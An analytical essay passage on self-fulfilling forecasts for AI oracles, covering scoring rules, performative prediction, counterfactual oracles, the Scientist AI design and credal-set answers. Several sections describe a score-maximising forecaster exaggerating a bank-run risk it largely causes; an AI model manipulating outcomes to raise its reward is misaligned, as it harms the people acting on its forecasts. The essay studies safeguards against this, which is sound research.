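The more closely the outcome depends on the forecast, the more a small change in the other facts shifts the self-consistent report. In the last row, which is the extreme case, 100% becomes the only self-consistent report if the system draws "yes" even slightly more often than it announced, and 0% becomes the only one if it draws "yes" slightly less often. So the truth-teller has infinitely many solutions only if the system draws its answer with exactly the stated probability, and a tiny bug in the random number generator could leave just one.

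### When the reaction function has a jump

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, considers a reaction function close to the truth-teller's. The event is one percentage point more likely than announced if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely if the forecast is above 50%. No single forecast is self-consistent, since each is wrong by one point. But a forecaster who chooses by coin toss between 50% and a number just above it is right on average, because the two errors cancel.

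More generally, Perdomo shows that forecasters can efficiently find randomised forecasts with this kind of accuracy, no matter how the outcome depends on the forecast, and without knowing g beforehand. This answers part of Palacio-Vera's worry. But Perdomo also thinks this kind of accuracy is less useful than it seems. In the example, the forecaster who hovers around 50% tells us nothing about which way the event will go. If the forecaster announced 0% or 100% instead, the forecast would be wrong by only one point, and we would know almost exactly what to expect.

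Perdomo describes a simple forecasting method, called K29, that produces accurate forecasts of this kind. It keeps a record of its past errors (outcome minus forecast) and chooses its next forecast using a weighted sum of them, where the weights depend on the forecast it is considering. It makes these checks in order:

1. If the sum for a forecast of 1 is zero or more, forecast 1.
2. Otherwise, if the sum for a forecast of 0 is zero or less, forecast 0.
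3. Otherwise, find a forecast in between for which the sum is zero.

For the truth-teller, g(p) = p. At the start there are no past errors, so the sum is zero and the method forecasts 1. The system then answers "yes", so the error is zero. The sum therefore stays at zero, and the method forecasts 1 in every later round and is always right. If a programmer had written the first two checks in the opposite order, the method would have forecast 0 in every round and also always been right. The system's answer depends on the order of two lines of code, which nobody would have thought of as a decision about how to answer the question.

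A related problem arises for systems that assign probabilities to sentences about themselves. *Logical Induction* (2016) discusses a sentence that amounts to "The probability I will later give this sentence is below 0.5". The sentence is true if that later probability is below 0.5 and false otherwise, so the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 at 0.5 and no probability is self-consistent. The system described in the paper gives the sentence a very low probability on the condition that its later probability is *exactly* 0.5, but a probability of roughly 0.5 on the condition that its later probability is *extremely close* to 0.5.

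Such a system can avoid contradiction because its estimates of its own probabilities are only approximate. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives a theorem that if the system's probability for a claim lies clearly inside some range, the system becomes almost certain of this. The theorem does not guarantee this within a small margin at the edges of the range, and the liar-like sentence depends on what happens there.

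If we replace "below" with "above" in the sentence, we get a truth-teller with a threshold. It is true if the later probability is above 0.5 and false otherwise, so only 0 and 1 are self-consistent, matching the two solutions of the original truth-teller. A system that draws its answer from its own forecast has infinitely many solutions, so the number depends on how we pose the question.

### What scoring rewards

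Rewarding a system for good forecasts may not settle which forecast it gives. The usual way to reward forecasters is with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its actual belief, as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. One example is the quadratic score, 1 − (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

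We can calculate the expected score for the truth-teller's counterpart. With probability p the answer is "yes" and the system loses (1 − p)². With probability 1 − p the answer is "no" and it loses p². The expected score is therefore

1 − p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = 1 − p(1 − p).

The same calculation for the liar's counterpart gives 3p(1 − p).

| Announced probability of "yes" | Expected score, liar | Expected score, truth-teller |
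|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

The liar has only one correct forecast, which also scores best. Every forecast in the table is correct for the truth-teller, but 50% scores lowest because the outcome is then most uncertain. A system that maximises its score will therefore make its answer certain. But "certainly yes" and "certainly no" both score 1, so the score doesn't settle the original question.

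We can break the tie between "certainly yes" and "certainly no" by deducting one point whenever the answer is "no". The scoring rule is still proper, because when the forecast doesn't affect the answer, the expected deduction is the same whatever the system announces. But for the truth-teller the expected score is now p², so the best forecast is "certainly yes". If we deducted the point for "yes" instead, the best forecast would be "certainly no". Someone choosing between these two rules for ordinary forecasting would have no reason to prefer either.

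### Why the best-scoring report can be wrong

When g(p) = p, every forecast is correct, so a system can pursue a higher score without losing accuracy. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is unusual. For any scoring rule that always penalises misreporting when forecasts have no effect, they find a reaction function for which exactly one forecast is self-consistent and some other forecast has a higher expected score.

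The proof starts from the truth-teller case, g(p) = p, where every forecast is correct. For any forecast p\* strictly between 0 and 1, some other forecast p′ has a higher expected score. Now suppose g changes slightly, so that the event's probability is a little closer to p\* than the forecast is. Then p\* is the only self-consistent report. But if the change is small enough, p′ loses so little expected score that it still beats p\*.

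This can happen even when forecasts have a fairly weak effect. Suppose, using our own numbers, that Heitzig's start-up has a chance of success g(p) = 0.6 + 0.25p, where p is the forecast. The only self-consistent report is 80%, with an expected quadratic score of 0.84. But a forecast of 95% has an expected score of about 0.85, even though the chance of success is then only about 84%. Exaggerating makes success more likely and therefore easier to predict, which raises the expected score by more than the inaccuracy lowers it.

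The bank-run example is more worrying. The self-consistent reports of 10% and 90% both have an expected quadratic score of 0.91, so the AI can expect to score equally well whether a run is unlikely or likely. A forecast that a run is certain has the highest expected score, 0.946. That forecast makes the chance of a run 94.6%, so the AI would do best by overstating a danger that it had largely created.

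Oesterheld and colleagues also show that such cases are common. If we draw g at random from a suitable class of smooth functions, a forecast strictly between 0 and 1 will almost never be both self-consistent and best-scoring. For yes-or-no events, someone who knows how strongly the forecast can affect the outcome can design a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like, but that rule penalizes the same mistake vastly more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When a yes-or-no event has several self-consistent reports, even a rule that works well for such events favours either the highest or the lowest of them.

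These results belong to the study of *performative prediction*, where predictions influence what they predict. A prediction is performatively stable if no other prediction would score better on the outcomes it produces, and performatively optimal if it scores best when each prediction is scored on the outcomes it would itself produce. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for probability forecasts like these, a forecast is stable exactly when it is self-consistent. So every forecast is stable for the truth-teller, but only 0 and 1 are optimal under the quadratic score. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable predictions to echo chambers, because the data the forecaster sees never contradict them.

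### What learning preserves

A system can also learn from its outcomes without taking account of its influence on them. Suppose that after each answer it moves its forecast a small fraction c of the way towards what happened:

new p = p + c(y − p).

We would make this correction to improve a forecast's quadratic score if we treated the outcome y as given. Since y is 1 with probability g(p), the average correction is c(g(p) − p). Oesterheld and colleagues derive a similar formula for other scoring rules, and in each case the average correction is zero at a self-consistent report.

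In the bank-run example, g(p) is less than p between 10% and 60%, and greater than p between 60% and 90%. A system that starts at 50% therefore tends to move down to 10%, while one that starts at 70% tends to move up to 90%. The self-consistent report of 60% is unstable because small departures from it tend to grow. For the liar's counterpart, the average correction is c(1 − 2p), which pushes every forecast towards 50%.

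For the truth-teller, the formula gives an average correction of c(p − p) = 0, whatever p is. A system that starts at 70% therefore has no tendency to move towards any other number, just as revising a guess about τ never changes it.

The starting value also matters if we train the system to raise its expected score, taking into account its own influence on the outcome. For the truth-teller, the slope of the expected score at a forecast of p is 2p − 1, which is positive above 50% and negative below. Training will therefore move a system that starts at 51% to 100%, and one that starts at 49% to 0%.

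Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, favour learning that treats the outcome as given. They argue that it leads to honest forecasts and that the system doesn't select among self-consistent reports to serve a goal. The report it reaches depends on where it started and on the details of the learning procedure. This seems better than a system that causes bank runs to improve its score, but starting values and procedural details have no particular connection with what would be good for the bank.

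Oesterheld and colleagues add that developers can reintroduce optimisation by trying many learning methods and keeping the one with the highest total score. They may then select a method that influences outcomes, even though no single correction rewards this. If we trained a hundred systems on the truth-teller from different starting values and kept the best scorer, it would tend to be one that started near 0 or 1.

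The correction is also zero only on average. If a system announces 70%, its forecast rises a little when it then says "yes" and falls by more when it says "no". If c stays the same throughout, the forecast keeps moving until it gets arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, because the corrections shrink to nothing only there. The forecast's expected value never changes, so a system that starts at 70% has a 70% chance of becoming certain of "yes" and a 30% chance of becoming certain of "no", without receiving evidence for either.

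### A system that counts its past answers

The forecast can settle somewhere in between if the corrections get smaller over time, as they do when the system bases its forecast on a tally of its own past answers. Suppose the tally starts with one "yes" and one "no". Each time someone asks the yes-question, the system announces the proportion of "yes" in the tally as its forecast, answers "yes" with that probability, and adds the answer to the tally.

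Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. We draw a ball at random from an urn with one white and one black ball, put it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeat. The proportion of white balls eventually settles near a fixed value, but that value is random.

We can see this in the first three answers. The chance of three "yes" answers is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. The chance of two "yes" answers followed by a "no" is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and the other two orders have the same chance, so the chance of exactly two is also 1/4. By symmetry, the chances of exactly one and of none are 1/4 each. The pattern continues, so after a thousand answers every number of "yes" answers from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely. In the long run, every frequency of "yes" is equally likely, whether 3% or 88%.

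The long-run frequency of "yes" depends mostly on the early answers. If the first ten are all "yes", the tally is eleven to one, and the expected long-run frequency is about 92%. The thousand-and-first answer changes the proportion by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A designer can reduce the influence of the early answers by starting with a larger tally. With fifty of each, the long-run frequency will usually be between 40% and 60%, but only because the designer chose that starting tally. In the liar's counterpart, the probability that the system says "yes" is the proportion of "no" in its tally. The frequency then approaches 50% whatever the starting tally, because an excess of either answer makes the other more likely.

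Every forecast the tally-keeping system makes is correct, since it always draws its answer with the probability it announced. Someone who read ten thousand of its answers and found that 88% were "yes" might conclude that it had a built-in tendency to say "yes", and the answers alone could not show that this was wrong. Any particular series of answers is exactly as likely as it would be if the system had used a fixed probability of "yes" throughout, picked at random between 0 and 1 beforehand. We could tell the two kinds of system apart by looking at the code, or by resetting the system and running it again. A system with a fixed probability of 88% would end up near 88% again, whereas the tally-keeping system could end up anywhere.

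## Asking what would happen if the answer were set from outside

The tally-keeping system is always right about itself because its answer follows its forecast. We can try to break this circle by asking instead what would happen if nobody read the answer, or if we had set the answer ourselves. The correct reply may then no longer depend on which reply the system gives. Researchers have designed AI oracles around both questions.

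### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle*, which answers as if nobody would ever read what it writes. They wanted to remove an oracle's incentive to manipulate its readers. The oracle works as follows:

1. It gives an answer o to a question about some quantity F, such as a company's profit.
2. With a small probability, an *erasure event* happens. Nobody sees the answer, but an automatic system records it, waits for the outcome, and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule.
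3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle is rewarded only when its answer is erased, so it does best by reporting the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. An unread answer doesn't normally affect F, so this expected value is a single definite number. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the oracle has no incentive to make its forecast come true, because what happens when people read the answer doesn't affect the reward.

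Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this on 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the oracle's forecast, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. If people did see it, the profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. A small neural network's error in predicting the first kind of profit fell to zero during training, but its error on the second kind did not.

We can see why from a company that would make 6 if nobody saw the forecast. The oracle predicts 6, people read this, and the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the prediction is correct only if nobody sees it. The self-consistent report was 10.5, because the company would make 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5 if people read that figure.

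Even that figure can depend on other forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that after an erasure we must not put the same question to a second oracle, since the first would then be forecasting a world in which we read the second one's answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that other AI systems might predict what the first system would have said, and predict that people will read it. It suggests asking about a world that contains no powerful AIs, because supposing only that nobody sees the first system's forecast would still let that forecast have an effect through the others. We could instead suppose that people ignore all such systems, but it would be odd for people to do that, so the forecast might describe a very strange world.

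### Deleting the answer to a question about the answer

Suppose we ask a counterfactual oracle "Will your answer to this question be yes?" Even if the answer is erased before anyone reads it, the automatic system has to record it in order to score it, so either reply would still be correct. The argument for a single definite number assumed that F doesn't depend on an unread answer, but here F is the answer.

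Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe an oracle whose answers people always read, but which can choose only from a short list, such as "yes" and "no". They say the worst questions for it are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes that outcome likely, because the oracle would then determine the outcome more than describe it. The yes-question is an extreme example of such questions.

We could go further and suppose that there is no answer at all. The question then has no subject, like a question about the colour of a letter that nobody wrote. It would be unreliable to reason that an answer that doesn't exist is not a yes, so the system should reply "no". That reply is correct once the system gives it, but the same reasoning would have the system reply "no" to "Will your answer to this question be no?", because an answer that doesn't exist is not a no either, and that reply is wrong as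 soon as the system gives it.

Heitzig raises a general objection of this kind. Once we have read the answer, the premise "assuming I never learn this answer" is false, and we knew when we asked that it would be. If the outcome depends on what we come to believe, the oracle has described a world we are not in.

Sometimes, though, we want to know about the world in which nobody reads the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that when we ask an oracle about future risks, we want its predictions to prevent themselves from coming true. If engineers learn that a dam would fail if nobody read the forecast, they have a good reason to repair it, and the forecast was not wrong just because the repaired dam holds. Heitzig's objection is stronger when a founder wants to know how her start-up will do now that her investors have seen the forecast. It is strongest for the yes-question,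 since we can't learn what the answer will be from a world without one.

I think the best reply to Heitzig is to change what the system is asked to suppose. He lists *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) among the proposals for counterfactual questions, but the question it describes doesn't suppose that the answer is deleted. *The Scientist AI* proposes asking the system how likely an event would be "if you were to output q", for different values of q. If the system then announces 80%, the reader is in the situation the system considered for q = 80%.

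This reply depends on the system answering such questions well, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring this is still an open problem. One difficulty is that we only observe what happens after the forecast the system actually released.

### Separating the Predictor from the answer

Bengio and colleagues formalise this approach in a design they call Scientist AI. Its central part, the *Predictor*, takes a statement and returns a probability that it is true. LawZero, the organisation developing the system, gives an example in *The Case for Scientist AI*: given "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", the Predictor might return 0.05. A separate part, the *Scaffold*, is code that calls the Predictor and determines what, if anything, to release to the user.

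The number that the Predictor computes can therefore differ from the number that the system releases. Let y be a statement, Q(y) the Predictor's probability for it, and R the number that the system releases in reply to the question whether y. The design requires the Predictor to be able to work out

Q(y | do(R = q)),

which is the probability of y if we set the released number to q.

The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation and marks something we set rather than observe. If we see a barometer fall, we expect rain, but if we push the needle down ourselves, we learn nothing about the weather. If we see a well-informed system announce a 90% chance of a bank run, we may infer that the bank's accounts look bad, but if we set the announcement to 90% ourselves, we learn nothing about the accounts, though depositors who read it may still panic. Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor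 to make this distinction, so that setting an output can change its probabilities for the future but not for the past.

The Predictor is trained to approximate a posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a prior on a fixed set of data. The prior assigns probabilities to different accounts of how the world works. Together, the prior and the data determine exactly one posterior probability for y, whether or not that probability would still be correct after the system released it, so the Predictor's target doesn't involve self-consistency.

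Training also gives the Predictor no reward for making its predictions come true. LawZero illustrates the danger with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. In this design, events after a prediction can enter only a later dataset, which developers use to train a later Predictor.

### Setting the answer to the yes-question

We can now ask the Predictor what would be true if we set the system's answer.

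| We set the answer to | Would the answer be yes? | Would the answer be no? |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" | yes | no |
| "no" | no | yes |

Every entry is definite, and none requires skill at forecasting. In both rows of the middle column, the correct reply matches the answer we set, as we would expect for the truth-teller's counterpart. In the last column it matches in neither row, as with the liar.

The statement "if we set the answer to yes, it would be yes" is true whether the system goes on to say "yes" or "no", and so is the corresponding statement about "no". We therefore can't use either to predict which answer the system will give. The same problem arises with probabilities. By setting the forecast to different values, the Predictor can work out the whole reaction function g. For the truth-teller's counterpart, g(p) = p, so the Predictor learns only that any forecast would be correct if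 the system announced it.

We also need to specify what we are setting. Otherwise, if we set the answer to "yes", we can't say whether another copy of the system given the same question would also output "yes". Setting the output of one machine does not affect the other copy. But the released predictor that Bengio and colleagues define gives one output for each query, so setting that output sets it for every copy.

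If we don't set anything and just ask the Predictor how likely the system is to say "yes", there is still a unique posterior probability, but it depends on what the prior assumes about the system's answers. Bengio and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. Any released forecast between 25% and 75% for an upward move is self-consistent. They assume a prior on which every possible released forecast is equally likely. Up and down are then symmetrical, and their condition that the Predictor must not favour particular consequences requires it to give exactly 50% for an upward first move.

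A footnote adds that if the prior had assigned probability 1 to the system releasing one particular self-consistent forecast, the posterior would have satisfied the same condition and could have been, say, 70%. So the Predictor's 50% depends on an assumption about what the system will release, much as the value of τ in a revision sequence depends on the starting guess.

The formal language makes the yes-question hard to ask directly. Bengio and colleagues build it in levels, starting with ordinary statements. Each further level adds statements about what the system releases in reply to questions from lower levels, so a question can't refer by name to its own released answer. This resembles Tarski's hierarchy, and Kripke's objection to Tarski seems to apply. "The word on the screen at noon is 'yes'" looks like an ordinary statement from the lowest level. But if someone asks the system at noon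 whether that statement is true, and the reply appears on that screen, the statement is about the system's own answer to the question.

### How the Scaffold chooses

The Scaffold still has to decide what to release. Bengio and colleagues state a consistency condition for the released number:

q = Q(y | do(R = q)).

In other words, q must be a self-consistent report by the Predictor's own estimate. They say there may be several such numbers or none, and that the Scaffold must choose between candidates by explicit criteria people can audit. The criteria they accept include performance on fixed data, the size of the mismatch between the two sides of the equation, and the predicted probability of a harmful event the designers specified.

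In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. If the designers have specified a bank run as the harm, the Scaffold can favor 10%. The design also includes a *Guardrail*, which compares the risk of releasing a forecast with the baseline, the probability of the event if the system declines to answer. If the baseline is 30%, releasing 90% would multiply the odds of a run by 21, from 3:7 to 9:1, and any reasonably strict Guardrail would block it. Releasing 10% would make a run less likely, so the Guardrail would allow it.

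Most people would be glad that the system chose 10%. But the forecast's accuracy doesn't explain the choice, since 90% would have been just as accurate. The system chose 10% because its designers wanted to avoid a bank run and wrote that goal into the Scaffold.

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a different kind of rule, which ignores consequences. It might, for example, pick the least committal prediction about the future. If this means the forecast closest to 50%, the rule picks 60% in the bank-run example, and a run is then six times as likely as after a forecast of 10%. The Predictor's estimates are the same under both rules, so we can't use them to choose between the rules. Ignoring consequences makes it harder for anyone to steer events through the forecast, but depositors may reasonably prefer the other rule.

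If no forecast is self-consistent, Bengio and colleagues allow the Scaffold to release one that comes as close as possible. This can also have unintended consequences. Take the school that gives extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below 50%, and suppose that a student's chance is 70% with help and 40% without. A forecast below 50% gets the student help and is wrong by more than 20 points. A forecast of exactly 50% is wrong by only 10 points, so the Scaffold releases it, and the student gets no help. Minimising the mismatch therefore lowers the student's chance of graduating by 30 points, even though it looks like a neutral criterion.

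None of these criteria helps much with the original questions. "Yes" and "no" both match perfectly for the yes-question, and usually neither does harm, while both are as wrong as possible for the no-question. The Scaffold can decline to answer, or the developer can add a rule such as "where both replies would be correct, say no".

Once there is a rule like this, the Predictor may be able to forecast the system's answer as it would the output of any other program. If it knows that the Scaffold follows the rule, it can conclude that the system will reply "no" to the yes-question. Setting the answer from outside showed what would follow from each reply, and the rule now determines which reply the system gives. The Predictor can use the rule this way only if the rule doesn't depend on the forecast. If the developer had written "release whatever answer the Predictor expects the system to release",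 the Predictor would have to forecast what the Scaffold will do, which would itself depend on that forecast.

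## Reporting a range fixed by rule instead of choosing one answer

Auditable criteria, like those Bengio and colleagues set for the Scaffold, still leave someone to choose between self-consistent reports. Heitzig would prefer to remove the choice, because he worries that an oracle with any freedom to choose could learn to use that freedom to bring about one outcome over another, even though every report it gives is correct.

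Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a credal set, which is a set of probabilities rather than a single probability, and that it compute this set by a rule fixed in advance. People may still react to the report, but Heitzig doesn't mind, since people consult an oracle in order to act on its reports.

### Sets that stay correct when announced

We first need a reaction function for sets, so let f(C) be the event's probability if the oracle announces the set C. If C contains only the number p, f({p}) is our earlier g(p). If C is the empty set, the oracle has told people nothing, so f(∅) is the baseline, which we call a.

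We could simply require that f(C) belong to C, so that the announced set includes the actual probability. But the set of all numbers from 0 to 1 always passes this test, and many smaller sets usually pass it too. Heitzig's condition is stricter. For any set C, let

F(C) = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

For each subset C′ of C, including the empty set and C itself, the event has some probability if the oracle announces C′. F(C) is the set of these probabilities. C is *strongly self-consistent* if F(C) = C, which means that announcing any subset of C leads to a probability in C, and every number in C results from announcing some subset of C.

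No single forecast was self-consistent for the school that gives extra help to students with forecasts below 50%, but a set can be. Suppose the school gives no help if it has no forecast, and gives help if any number in a reported set is below 50%. Then the set {40%, 70%} is strongly self-consistent:

| What the oracle announces | What the school does | Chance of graduating |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | no help | 40% |
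| 40% | help | 70% |
| 70% | no help | 40% |
| 40% or 70% | help | 70% |

The oracle reports "40% or 70%", the student gets help, and the actual chance is 70%, which is in the set. If the school instead looked at the midpoint, 55%, the same report would still be correct, but the student would get no help.

*Indeterminate Truth and Credences* takes a similar approach to belief. It uses fixed points from theories of truth to find indeterminate states of belief that do not undermine themselves, in some situations that philosophers had discussed as challenges for rationality.

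Going through all the subsets also makes F monotone, like Kripke's rule for "true". When C grows, it keeps its old subsets, so F(C) never loses members. The Knaster–Tarski theorem then guarantees that there is a smallest set with F(C) = C, which is the intersection of all sets with F(C) ⊆ C. (Fitting's argument for Kripke's smallest fixed point has the same form.) Heitzig wants the oracle to report this smallest set, which we can call the *least answer*.

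The least answer always contains the baseline, because the empty set is a subset of every set. If the forecast has no effect on the event, as with an eclipse, every announcement leads to the same probability, and the least answer contains only that number.

### The start-up, worked through

We can build the least answer by starting with the empty set and applying F again and again. Heitzig does this for a start-up whose chance of success, after a forecast of p, is

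g(p) = p − (25/12)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(p + 1/3).

The self-consistent reports are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. Announcing a forecast between 0.1 and 0.8 makes the actual chance lower than the forecast, and announcing one between 0.8 and 0.9 makes it higher. So 0.8 is the threshold between a pessimistic outcome and an optimistic one.

If the oracle announces several numbers, the founder looks at the lowest and the highest. Let m be the midpoint between them and w the distance. Then

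f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) × g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

The second term is there because ambiguity unsettles the founder. The wider the range, the more it pulls the chance of success towards the baseline of 0.4. The first stages are:

| Stage | New results | Set so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | empty |
| 1 | f(∅) = 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | f({0.40}) = 0.31 | 0.31, 0.40 |
| 3 | f({0.31}) = 0.23 and f({0.31, 0.40}) = 0.27 | 0.23, 0.27, 0.31, 0.40 |

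Stage 4 can have up to 16 members and stage 5 up to 65,536. Eventually the set fills the range from 0.10 to about 0.26, with some isolated points above that, up to 0.40. It never reaches 0.8 or 0.9, because the baseline is below the threshold and the process moves downwards from there. If the oracle announces this set, Heitzig's formula gives the start-up a 22% chance of success, which is in the set.

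The finite stages can approach a number without ever including it. Suppose g(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p, the baseline is 0.4, and people react only to the highest number they hear. The stages then add 0.45, 0.475, 0.4875 and so on, but never 0.5, although announcing the whole infinite list would make the probability 0.5. Heitzig therefore allows only sets that include any number their members get arbitrarily close to. He proves that if f is continuous, adding these numbers after all the finite stages gives the least answer among such sets.

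The founder may want to know that a forecast of 0.9 would also have come true. For this, Heitzig offers an even-handed variant, which starts from a set containing the baseline and every self-consistent report. Applying F to this set returns all its members and perhaps others, so we can repeat the step until nothing new appears. For the start-up, the result is everything from 0.10 to 0.90. Announcing that range gives the start-up a 41% chance of success, close to its chance if the oracle had stayed silent.

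### From the baseline to a self-fulfilling forecast

A report with gaps in it is awkward to use, so Heitzig also considers an oracle that may report only intervals and fills in the gaps at every stage. He proves a simple result for this case under two conditions:

- g is continuous and never decreases, so a higher forecast never makes the event less likely.
- Announcing a range never leads to a probability outside the range of probabilities that its individual numbers would lead to.

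The least answer is then the interval between the baseline a and p\*, the limit of the sequence a, g(a), g(g(a)), and so on. If someone starts out believing a, asks a single-number oracle what will happen given that belief, adopts the answer, and keeps repeating this, their belief converges to p\*.

Because g never decreases, the sequence can move in only one direction, and it can't leave the range from 0 to 1, so it converges to a limit. That limit is self-consistent because g is continuous. Any strongly self-consistent interval must contain a, so it must also contain g(a), every later member of the sequence, and the limit. Therefore no smaller interval is strongly self-consistent.

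In the bank-run example, an oracle following this rule with a baseline of 30% reports "between 10% and 30%", and the chance of a run is then between 10% and about 25%. The start-up example breaks the second condition, because the founder's unease about ambiguity can push the chance outside the permitted range. Restricting that example to intervals still gives 0.10 to 0.40.

Heitzig rejects the perhaps more natural rule of reporting the interval from the baseline to the *nearest* stable report, partly because such reports may not be self-consistent. Suppose the start-up's baseline were 0.55, which is closer to 0.9 than to 0.1. The rule would give the interval from 0.55 to 0.90, but announcing 0.55 would lower the chance of success to 0.48, which is outside that interval. He also objects that choosing the nearer endpoint would bring back the discretion he wants to remove.

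Heitzig's rule keeps the baseline in the reported interval however quickly people would move away from it. For example, with g(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p and a baseline of 30%, the rule gives the interval from 30% to 50%, although repeated forecasting would settle at 50% from any starting point. Other ways of updating credal sets can lead to the same final set from every starting set. *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (Caprio, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this happens when the random processes behind an update steadily bring different probability distributions together. The paper also proves general results about least and greatest fixed points for such sets.

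### A precise answer for the truth-teller and a vague one for the liar

We can apply the rule to a system that announces a probability of answering "yes" and then draws its answer. For the truth-teller's counterpart, f({p}) = p. The first stage gives {a}. The second adds f({a}), which is also a, so the set stays the same and the least answer is the single number a. However, every number from 0 to 1 is self-consistent, so the even-handed variant gives the whole range, which rules out no probability.

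For the liar's counterpart, suppose the oracle reports intervals and f(C) is 1 minus the midpoint of C. With a baseline of 0.4, the first stage gives 0.4 and the second adds 0.6. For any interval between 0.4 and 0.6, the midpoint and 1 minus the midpoint both lie in that range, so the least answer is the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. The even-handed variant, which starts with 0.5 as well as the baseline, gives the same interval.

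| Baseline | Truth-teller, least answer | Truth-teller, even-handed | Liar, either variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| 40% | 40% | 0% to 100% | 40% to 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% to 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 0% to 100% | 10% to 90% |

These results are nearly the reverse of what we might have hoped for. The liar has exactly one self-consistent forecast, 50%, but the rule gives a range unless the baseline is also 50%. The truth-teller has infinitely many self-consistent forecasts, yet the least answer is one exact number, which comes entirely from the baseline.

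The liar's result also matters for ordinary forecasts that people react against. For the candidate whose supporters stay at home when she looks safe, g(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, and the only self-consistent report is 60%. But if her baseline is 80% and voters react to the midpoint, Heitzig's rule gives "between 50% and 80%". We lose a precise and correct forecast, even though the oracle had no choice of reports to abuse. A designer could add an exception for questions with only one self-consistent report, but a slight change in the reaction function might then add a second one and change the answer abruptly.

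A slight bias in how the system draws its answer turns the report for the truth-teller from an exact number into a range. With a baseline of 40%, the report becomes 40% to 100% if the system says "yes" one percentage point more often than it announces, and 0% to 40% if it says "yes" one point less often.

### What would have happened if the system had said nothing

The baseline for a bank or a start-up is a fact about the world, though it may be hard to find out, but it is less clear what the baseline should be for a question about the system's own answer. If a system declines to answer the yes-question, it hasn't said "yes", so we might set the probability of "yes" to 0. The least answer is then 0%, and the system says "no".

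But suppose we ask the same system for the probability that it will say "no", and it draws its answer from that forecast. If it declines, it hasn't said "no" either, so this baseline is also 0%. The least answer is again 0%, so the system says "yes". Asking about "no" instead of "yes" has reversed its answer, even though the rule treats high and low probabilities alike. This happens because declining is a third possibility, so the two baselines don't add up to 100%.

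We could avoid the reversal by counting declining as "no". The baseline for "yes" is then 0 and the baseline for "no" is 1, and the system says "no" in both cases. If declining counts as "yes" instead, the system says "yes" in both. Another option is to use the probability that the system would say "yes" if it had to answer *without* making a forecast first. If that is 88%, the least answer is 88%. This seems the most informative baseline because it reflects how the system behaves, but it is no longer what happens when the oracle stays silent.

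Even for questions about the outside world, "saying nothing" can mean more than one thing. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) discusses a similar problem for AI agents that designers penalise for changing the world too much. The designers can compare the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start, or if it did nothing from the previous step on, but neither kind of inaction is always safe.

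Suppose the newspaper's AI has published a forecast about the bank every morning for years. If the AI had never existed, the chance of a run might be 30%. If it publishes nothing this morning, readers may suspect bad news, and the chance might be 65%. Heitzig's rule reports 10% to 30% if the baseline is 30%, and 65% to 90% if the baseline is 65%. Bengio and colleagues note that their Guardrail's comparison with the baseline assumes that withholding a forecast is the conservative option. They add that cases where abstaining is itself risky need a separate analysis.

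### Kripke's order and Heitzig's

Kripke and Heitzig both start from nothing, apply a monotone rule repeatedly, and take the smallest result that the rule leaves unchanged. Kripke's construction gives the truth-teller no value, but Heitzig's least answer gives it an exact value.

The two orders differ in what "smallest" means. Mackereth describes Kripke's order as one of "determinateness". Higher fixed points settle more sentences, so the smallest settles the fewest. Heitzig orders sets of probabilities by inclusion. A larger set contains more probabilities that the event might have, so the smallest set is the most precise. A forecaster who says "exactly 40%" commits to more than one who says "between 0% and 100%", yet Heitzig calls his least answer the least committal.

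Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015) keeps Kripke's order and adds probabilities. It assigns probabilities to a set of possible worlds and evaluates sentences in stages at every world. Suppose there are three equally likely worlds, and a sentence is so far true in one, false in another and undecided in the third. Its probability is then between 1/3 and 2/3. If a later stage decides the sentence in the third world, the range shrinks to a single number. Ranges therefore get narrower at later stages, whereas Heitzig's sets get larger.

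The liar λ stays undecided in every world, so we can say only that its probability is between 0 and 1. By the same reasoning, if we start with nothing decided, the truth-teller τ also gets the range from 0 to 1. This agrees with Heitzig's even-handed variant but not with his least answer. To give τ a probability of 0.4 in Campbell-Moore's construction, we would have to start by making it true in worlds with a total probability of 0.4 and false in the rest. Heitzig's baseline also settles the answer for the truth-teller's counterpart, but it is easier to overlook because it is part of the rule.

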